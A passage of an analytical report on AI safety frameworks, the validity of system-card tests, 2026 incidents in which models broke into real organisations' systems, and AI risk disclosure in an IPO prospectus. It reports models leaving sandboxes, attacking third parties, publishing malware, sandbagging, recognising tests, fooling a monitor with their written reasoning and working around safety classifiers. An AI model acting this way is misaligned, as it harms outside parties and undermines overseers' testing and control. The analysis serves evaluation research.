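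The detailed scores are more useful than the totals. Every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how it would measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Most kept wide discretion over major decisions, such as whether to pause development. Several judged their own risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

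A framework's score is weak evidence of how a developer behaves. A developer with an internal audit team that its framework never mentions would score zero on that criterion, while one that promises a team but never hires anyone would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A developer could therefore raise its score by copying its competitors' best paragraphs. Scoring would have done some good if the developer then followed those commitments, but otherwise the copying would be another case of gaming.

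Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have issued new versions of their frameworks since Stelling and colleagues published their scores. Anthropic's score of 34 percent, for instance, predates the major rewrite of its framework in February 2026.

Broader indices have similar limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether developers disclose certain kinds of information, and according to Zhu, transparency on this measure declined after an initial improvement. This leaves readers with less information to check, but a developer can disclose less without its models becoming more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six domains and, as Stelling and colleagues note, covers safety practices beyond the frameworks. It could therefore reveal more about conduct, provided the evidence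 for each indicator goes beyond what the developer says about itself.

### The case for changing a framework

Developers have good reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone had much experience of testing for dangerous capabilities, and a threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may be useless by 2026. Both states require developers to review their frameworks annually, and the EU code requires them to keep their frameworks up to date. A developer that could never loosen a commitment would also be reluctant to make an ambitious one.

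Anthropic made this case when it dropped several commitments in version 3.0, including some to pause training unilaterally. It said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. If competitors keep training, a pause by one careful company might only put them ahead. But a commitment that lapses when it becomes hard to keep gives the public little protection, and critics can fairly ask why Anthropic made it.

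Some replacements could be improvements. Anthropic had promised a full assessment whenever a model became notably more capable (roughly the gain expected from four times the computing power) or after six months of further refinement. It replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Outsiders can check a regular schedule more easily than a technical trigger, but a scheduled report could come too late if a model improves suddenly. Zhu codes this change as a weakening, though an expert could reasonably disagree.

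Regulation can lead a company to weaken a commitment. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every 12 months, the legal minimum, and wrote in its changelog that it had adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations".

None of this explains why a developer would leave a change out of its account. Google DeepMind could have told readers that it had removed the 2020–2024 baseline and why. A developer with 86 changes to list can put a short summary at the top, since readers might otherwise miss the important ones.

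### What regulators can do with the filings

In California, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. New York's maximum is the same for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Penalties of this size may not deter a developer that expects to earn far more by releasing a model early, although a lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

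Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but has no specific power to demand the records behind them. The law protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously within the company. Regulators may therefore depend on whistleblowers to learn that a developer has ignored its framework.

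The EU has stronger powers to investigate. According to the Future of Life Institute, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. The Commission can therefore question a developer about a filing and test the answers against the model.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether any of these regulators is using the filings well. A lawsuit in California would normally leave a public record, but a private warning or an unread report would not. California must publish its first annual summary of incidents by January 2027, and New York must do so a year later, but both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated. Readers might learn that developers reported six incidents, but not which developers' safety frameworks had failed to prevent them.

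## Do the test results in system cards predict how models behave in use?

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model it offers only to selected partners, runs to more than 300 pages. Its summary rates "alignment risk", the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "very low". Getting from test scores to that rating takes several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

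### From a score to a rating

Suppose a card reports that a model did something destructive in 2 of 1,000 simulated office tasks, and rates its overall risk as very low. To accept that rating, the reader has to assume that the count measures the model's tendency to destroy things. It may not, if the tasks gave the model few opportunities to do so or the grading software missed some cases. The reader also has to assume that the model acts the same way for customers, whose tasks may be longer and whose files are real.

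Someone then has to rate the behaviour. If customers run 100 million tasks a month, a rate of 0.2 percent means 200,000 destructive actions. Most of these might only delete drafts. The right rating depends on how bad the worst few would be and whether safeguards would stop them, and the test measured neither.

Tests of capability and tests of tendency go wrong in different ways. A model that breaks into a practice server once has shown that it can. A model that fails may still be capable of it, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or it may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test of tendency, good behaviour may be falsely reassuring, because even a thousand good runs may have missed the conditions that lead to bad behaviour. Asma Shora, writing in the Hindustan Times, argues that developers mostly evaluate capabilities and should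 spend more on studying tendencies.

Developers don't claim that test scores alone show how a model will behave in use. OpenAI, for example, calls its published results "one part of our decision-making", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

### Does a test measure what its name promises?

A safety test can largely measure a model's general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each of dozens of models a single capability score, based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely results on each safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions) followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher benchmark scores as progress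 on safety.

The score on such a benchmark adds little to what a reader could predict from the model's general ability. The benchmark still has some value, since a model that knows more may mislead people less.

Later research found weaknesses in benchmarks of all kinds. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks lacked a clear definition of what they were supposed to measure, and only about 16 percent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

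The choice of test can also change which model looks worst. After several of its models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, Anthropic built new tests of reckless behaviour. In one, models attempted a hacking exercise that they could not solve within the rules, and Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, models worked on ordinary software tasks that they could not finish without leaving their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them.

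Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, but it committed a severely harmful act in 33 percent of the hacking runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave in 70 percent of runs, the highest rate in Anthropic's chart, although the caption lists Mythos 5 as the highest. Across the eight models in both charts, the rank correlation between the two tests is zero, so knowing how the models ranked on one test would not have helped predict how they ranked on the other.

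Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and Anthropic warns against using the tests for fine comparisons. But a system card that reported only one of the tests could easily have led readers to worry about the wrong model.

Graders can fail too, especially when one model grades another. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, itself a Claude model, over the record of Mythos 5's attack. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written claim that the environment was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

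### Would the model act the same way outside the test?

Pre-release safety testing has become less reliable, according to IBM's summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. One likely reason is that models can recognise when they are being tested, which developers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured this by asking models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

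System cards often report how frequently a model mentions that it might be in a test. This figure can badly understate how often the model recognises a test. In the main audit of Claude Opus 4.7, fewer than 1 percent of transcripts mentioned evaluation, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models.

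The next model, Opus 4.8, mentioned tests more often, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Opus 4.8*, but another set of measurements suggested the opposite. Anthropic called Mythos 5's rates of test recognition "significant, and not always verbalized".

Some algebra shows how recognition distorts a result. Let a be the rate of misbehaviour when a model takes its situation for a test, and b the rate when it takes it for real. If the model recognises a share r of tests, and mistakes a share w of real situations for tests, then:

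rate in the test = ra + (1 − r)b

rate in use = wa + (1 − w)b

difference = (r − w)(a − b)

Suppose a model recognises 60 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real situations for tests. If it misbehaves 1 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't, it misbehaves in 2.6 percent of tests and 4.8 percent of real situations. If it instead misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 1 percent when it doesn't, it misbehaves in 3.4 percent of tests and 1.2 percent of real situations.

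Anthropic found that in every run of its hacking exercise where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, the model's written reasoning showed it treating the situation as at least partly fake. In 76 percent of those runs it called the whole environment a simulation, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. This is the opposite of the pattern researchers usually worry about, in which models behave better when they suspect a test. A model like this might be safe in most ordinary use but dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for a simulated one.

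But the model's stated belief is weak evidence. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of an exercise. By September, Anthropic thought the model's reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion. When researchers reran parts of the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

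The conditions a model works under can affect its behaviour at least as much as whether it recognises that it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then built a test of how often its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of a commercial product. A test of the model alone might therefore greatly exaggerate the danger to customers, and a test of the product could miss a danger inside the laboratory.

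Task difficulty also mattered. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A safety test made only of solvable tasks would have missed most of this behaviour.

### Does the evidence support the rating?

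In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of the report.

METR (2026) agreed with the rating but found parts of the argument weak. It thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have made the alignment tests less sensitive, and it knew of minor misbehaviour those tests had missed. It was also more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore depended partly on evidence from public use, which a developer doesn't have when it rates a model before release.

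*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that in places the card's "reassurance outruns the evidence". It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but it questions Anthropic's decision not to write a new risk report on the grounds that the model was no more capable than an earlier one, Claude Mythos Preview. A model's capability limits the harm it can do, but a less capable model can still be more reckless.

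In July, Anthropic also relied on an earlier rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 cites the "very low" rating of Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but more safeguards. Anthropic looked for new alignment problems in Opus 5 and reported none, but if it had misjudged Fable 5, it could easily have misjudged Opus 5 in the same way.

Anthropic's ratings have varied much less than its models' behaviour. The table compares the ratings with results from the two recklessness tests that Anthropic built after the incidents. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on that model's card, gives the rating for Opus 4.7, and Mowshowitz quotes the one for Opus 4.8. The rating for Sonnet 5 is from its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

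| Model | Published rating of alignment risk | Runs with a severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | Unchanged from Opus 4.7 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | Very low | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models | 12% | 26% |
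| Opus 5 | Relies on Fable 5's "very low" | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Low | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 came out in the same month with the same basic rating, though Mythos 5 was almost seven times as likely to do something severely harmful in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 on both tests but has a worse rating.

A rating can reasonably differ from these results because it also reflects a model's capabilities, its safeguards and how uncertain the developer is. The test rates are probably higher than they would be on a fixed set of tasks, because an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. But readers can't use such similar ratings to tell very different models apart.

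The wording of the risk ratings is also hard to interpret. The summary of Mythos 5's card originally gave its alignment risk as "low", and 16 days later Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. In September, the same one-word difference marked a real change in Anthropic's assessment of its latest model. The summaries don't give a probability for either phrase, so readers can't tell how large the change was.

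### What the incidents were, and what the ratings covered

The attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

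| Model responsible | Event | Rating on record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal research model | Did most of the damage at Hugging Face | None to compare, since OpenAI did not intend to release it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems in January | "Very low but not negligible", for the finished model |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs | "Very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
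| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | "Very low" |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into a company's application, then stopped | None to compare, since it was an internal test model |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model, played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the model's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and reduced its other safeguards, so a rating of the commercial version would not have covered these conditions.

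In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

None of these events was a catastrophe, so none directly contradicts a rating of catastrophic risk. They also happened in tests, without the safeguards on the models customers use. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July.

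However, Anthropic also said at the launch that Mythos 5's measured misbehaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The system card warned that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, so readers could have expected this kind of behaviour, but not its severity. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave conflicting signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

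Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and attributes the change from its earlier rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents. The card also reports that, during use inside the company, monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs they examined. This figure measures behaviour in use more directly than a test score does, but it counts only what the monitors noticed.

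The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's incidents as a problem with its evaluation supply chain rather than four independent failures by models. No model could have reached those companies without the configuration error, but the error doesn't explain why the models behaved so differently once they were online. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise included it and continued the attack. When Anthropic reran parts of that record with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 continued much less often. Similar clues that the systems were real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour.

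### When developers act on their own tests

Test results can also lead a developer to withhold a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI evidently took the test results seriously, because it gave up a release over them, which is expensive. The decision doesn't show whether the results accurately predicted behaviour in use, because customers never used the model. The decision also came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had much more reason to be cautious, so it is weak evidence of how the company treated earlier warnings.

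Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with practice at accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual recklessness. The difference in test results was in the right direction, but it was too small to outweigh the employees' preference.

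Developers also disclosed much of the evidence against their own models. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records, and the two organisations it first managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's record is more mixed. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI found its own connection to the attack four days later and disclosed it the next day. But on 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

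### What a few incidents can show about a rating

A single incident can be strong evidence about a tendency if readers know how many similar opportunities the model had. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is reckless and would attack a real company in half of all badly configured tests. Otherwise it is careful and would do so in 2 percent of them. If the model attacks in the only such test it faces, the probability that it is reckless rises to:

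(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 86 percent

But if the model faced 100 such tests and attacked in only one, it is almost certainly careful. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 69 million. That figure is no more useful than Transocean's fleet-wide average, because most of the transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, let alone an impossible exercise with an open internet connection. Anthropic hasn't published the relevant number, which is how many runs combined those conditions.

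Good behaviour in a single incident can also mislead. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. In July the company said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but that it needed more testing to be confident. Anthropic later reran the model from points before it had stopped, and in most of those runs the model continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been luck.

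Whether incidents are known depends on how well people have looked for them. When METR drew some confidence from Opus 4.6's weeks of public use, an early version of the model had already broken into real systems during a test in January, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew. Anthropic's first search in July also missed the incident. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but a record of the incident would have been relevant to its judgement.

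These incidents show that Anthropic's audits could miss serious misbehaviour before release. Since the ratings relied partly on those audits, Anthropic had good reason to be less confident in the ratings, even though no catastrophe had occurred. The incidents can't settle whether the risk of catastrophe is low or very low, because a year without a catastrophe would be almost equally likely in either case.

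## What do AI developers tell investors about safety?

On 26 October 2026, less than seven weeks after publishing its study of the break-ins, Anthropic described them to potential shareholders in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The prospectus is part of Form S-1, a registration statement filed with the SEC. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but it was writing for people deciding whether to buy shares, and the law required it to tell them only what mattered to that decision.

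### What a prospectus has to disclose

A company must disclose material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court told judges to decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude. The SEC checks that the disclosure is adequate, but it doesn't judge whether the shares are a good investment or whether the product is safe.

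An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treated "rogue AI" as an operational risk that reaches shareholders through lawsuits and tighter regulation. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so if an accident has probability p and does damage H, and the company is worth V, their expected loss is at most:

p × min(H, V)

Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would do $10 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so its shareholders' expected loss is at most $1.1 billion.

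Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Fortune (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Why the lists are long and have no numbers

Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact, or omitted a fact needed to stop it from misleading them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Damages can't exceed the offer price, which totals about $81.3 billion for the 980 million shares that Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold at $83 each.

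A company that leaves out a risk may face a lawsuit if the risk materialises, while adding a warning takes only a paragraph. SEC rules discourage generic warnings and require a summary if the risk section runs to more than 15 pages, but they don't require probabilities. A probability would also give a plaintiff a specific claim to challenge. If a developer put the annual chance of a serious breach at 1 percent when its own staff had estimated 3 percent, investors could argue that it had misled them. Neither estimate would contradict a statement that a breach "could" occur.

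Investors seem to benefit from detail about companies' risks. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how often companies' risk sections named particular people, places, dates and amounts. Markets reacted more strongly to the more specific reports, and analysts were better able to assess the companies' risks.

Warnings protect a company less in an IPO than afterwards. In 1995 Congress shielded many forecasts from lawsuits if they came with meaningful warnings, but it excluded IPOs. Companies going public have to rely on an older, judge-made doctrine that a specific enough warning can stop a forecast from being misleading. In 1993, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by investors who had bought bonds in Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, because the prospectus had warned them in detail that the casino might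 not earn enough to repay its debts. The court added that a vague, standard warning would not have been enough.

Neither rule protects a false statement about the past or present. A warning that something could happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2023 an appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue over such a warning, because Facebook had described the misuse of users' data as a possibility after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused some. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to disclose past incidents as well as warn about future ones.

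Buyers may still struggle to use these rights. The Supreme Court held in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023) that they must show that their shares came from the registered offering. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic's employees, apart from its founders, could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading. Someone who bought on the exchange that day may be unable to prove that their shares came from the offering rather than from an employee.

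### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO prospectus to the SEC on 1 June. By September, 80 of the draft's 261 pages concerned risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says AI may pose existential risks to humanity in IPO prospectus*. In the public version, 93 of 335 pages concerned risk, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which also develops AI (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

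The length of the risk section in an IPO filing is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's product is. Anthropic's was 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400.

Some of the warnings concern safety testing. Anthropic acknowledged that models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also warned that, because its models increasingly do its research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

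Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November to add its third-quarter results and on 10 November to add a price range. The 10 November version still included the warning that AI could outpace the company's safety measures, according to *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). By November it was trying to raise $30 billion privately before a possible IPO early in 2027. Investors cannot compare the two companies' warnings until OpenAI makes a filing public.

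### The prospectus beside the safety documents

Anthropic's system cards and risk reports cover some of the same dangers as its prospectus, usually in more detail. In the September draft of the prospectus, the company called models' awareness of testing "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, it reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. It found these signs using tools that read a model's internal states.

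The 43 percent figure is more useful than the warning, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Readers therefore can't tell whether the audit makes the model look too safe or too dangerous. Outsiders also can't repeat the measurement without access to the model's internal states.

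Anthropic also warned investors that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It had rated this kind of risk "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims that a critic can dispute individually. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists.

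Phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are consistent with a wide range of risks. Suppose this kind of misalignment always leads to catastrophe unless someone prevents it. If "very unlikely" means a 1 percent chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" means a 70 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, the remaining risk is 0.3 percent. If they mean 5 percent and 55 percent, it is 2.25 percent, more than seven times as high. Even so, the risk report's claims are easier to test against later evidence than a statement that a model "could" cause harm, which almost nothing could disprove.

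The two documents differ less on whether development will outpace evaluation. In August Anthropic reported signs that its models were getting better at automating research, and it revised the threshold at which its safety framework treats this as dangerous. That report indicates that the change has begun, while the prospectus says only that it might go too far. To check either statement, readers would need to know how long a full evaluation takes and how much time Anthropic allows for one.

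The prospectus is most specific about the break-ins. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic told investors the models had worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time, and that one had used a password it found to gain administrator access and reach someone's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight. Anyone with the transcripts could check this, and investors who sued might be able to obtain them.

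Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for incidents. The July scan that missed the fourth incident covered about 141,000 transcripts. The wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude, which found no further cases as serious. The prospectus omits these details, so its readers can't judge how likely it is that Anthropic missed something else.

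### Candour or understatement?

Mills called these the "wildest IPO risk factors in history". Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, was less surprised by the length. He noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. The content is harder to dismiss as routine, since few companies tell investors that their products might resist being shut down. But the warnings also support Anthropic's sales pitch, because a company that presents itself as the responsible developer of a dangerous technology benefits if buyers believe the technology is dangerous.

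Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic understated the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating most alignment problems as ordinary business difficulties. The wording supports his first point, since Anthropic wrote that people had raised concerns about existential risk "both within our organization" and outside it, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

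Those people include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has publicly put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, as Nolan noted. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He added that the risk from current models is low and that his concern is superintelligence.

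Anthropic could reply that investors already had access to these estimates, and that the estimates concern AI in general rather than its own products. But someone who read only that people had raised concerns would not guess that the chief executive put the risk at 10 percent or more. The threat of a lawsuit can't deter this kind of understatement, because no investor would survive the disaster to sue, but it can still deter a company from playing down smaller disasters.

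### Would investors demand better controls?

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, hopes that shareholders will become a powerful new constituency for AI safety. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, she argues that public pressure for regulation has been weak partly because safety failures cost most people nothing directly. She says an accident would cost them money once their pensions depend on AI companies' share prices.

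Zhang proposes regulating critical safety controls with rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires managers to assess whether their controls over financial reporting work, and many companies must have an independent auditor check the assessment. Managers must also disclose any "material weakness", a flaw that could let a serious error in the accounts go unnoticed.

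Anthropic has already told investors that its monitoring has gaps. Under Zhang's proposal, its managers might also have to decide whether those gaps amount to a material weakness, and an auditor would test their answer. Managers who left the gaps open would then face consequences.

Financial auditors can compare a company's records with its bank balance, but a safety auditor has no equivalent for catastrophic risk. The rules would also take time to apply. A newly listed company doesn't have to assess its financial controls until its second annual report. If safety rules had the same delay, a company that listed in November 2026 would first report in early 2028.

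Shareholders also have little power to replace Anthropic's managers. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the ordinary shareholders, elects four of the seven directors. Investors who want better controls can sell their shares or sue, but can't outvote the founders. The same arrangement protects managers from investors who want less caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts could judge the company "too safe" if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

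### When companies claim too much

Companies can also mislead investors by exaggerating what their AI does, which regulators call "AI washing". The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers.

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
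| Global Predictions | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation | Its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders | Most orders needed human help | No penalty |
| Nate | Its shopping app completed purchases automatically | Workers did so by hand | Civil and criminal fraud charges against its founder in 2025 |

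In these cases, investigators could establish whether a system existed or who was doing its work. They would find it much harder to prove that a developer had exaggerated its model's safety, particularly if the developer had only called the risk "low".

Many companies' warnings about AI are vague too. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Marin and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024, but many of the warnings were generic or gave little detail on how the company was addressing the risk.

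### Can the law reach an overstated safety claim?

The SEC has penalised false reassurance about safety in other industries. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing already knew from an internal review that a flight-control system posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings.

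Investors can also sue over a safety statistic. Massey Energy had advertised its low injury rate, a measure much like the one behind Transocean's bonuses. Then, in 2010, an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people. Shareholders argued that the rate and the company's statements about putting safety first had misled them. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives customers some protection by enforcing a general ban on deceptive business practices. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detect weapons. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv paid no fine. The FTC generally can't fine a company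 for a first deception of this kind, though it can seek penalties if the company breaks the resulting order.

Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September. The investigation doesn't establish that any developer broke the law. If the FTC is examining safety claims, it will probably find it easiest to act against a developer that promised something measurable, as Evolv did.

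Many of Anthropic's claims are less precise. The company told investors that it has strict guardrails designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A guardrail designed to block misuse can still fail, so a single failure wouldn't make the statement false.

On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further and promised "unequivocally" that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident of their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. The two positions may be compatible, since a company can delay an unsafe model without slowing its overall progress.

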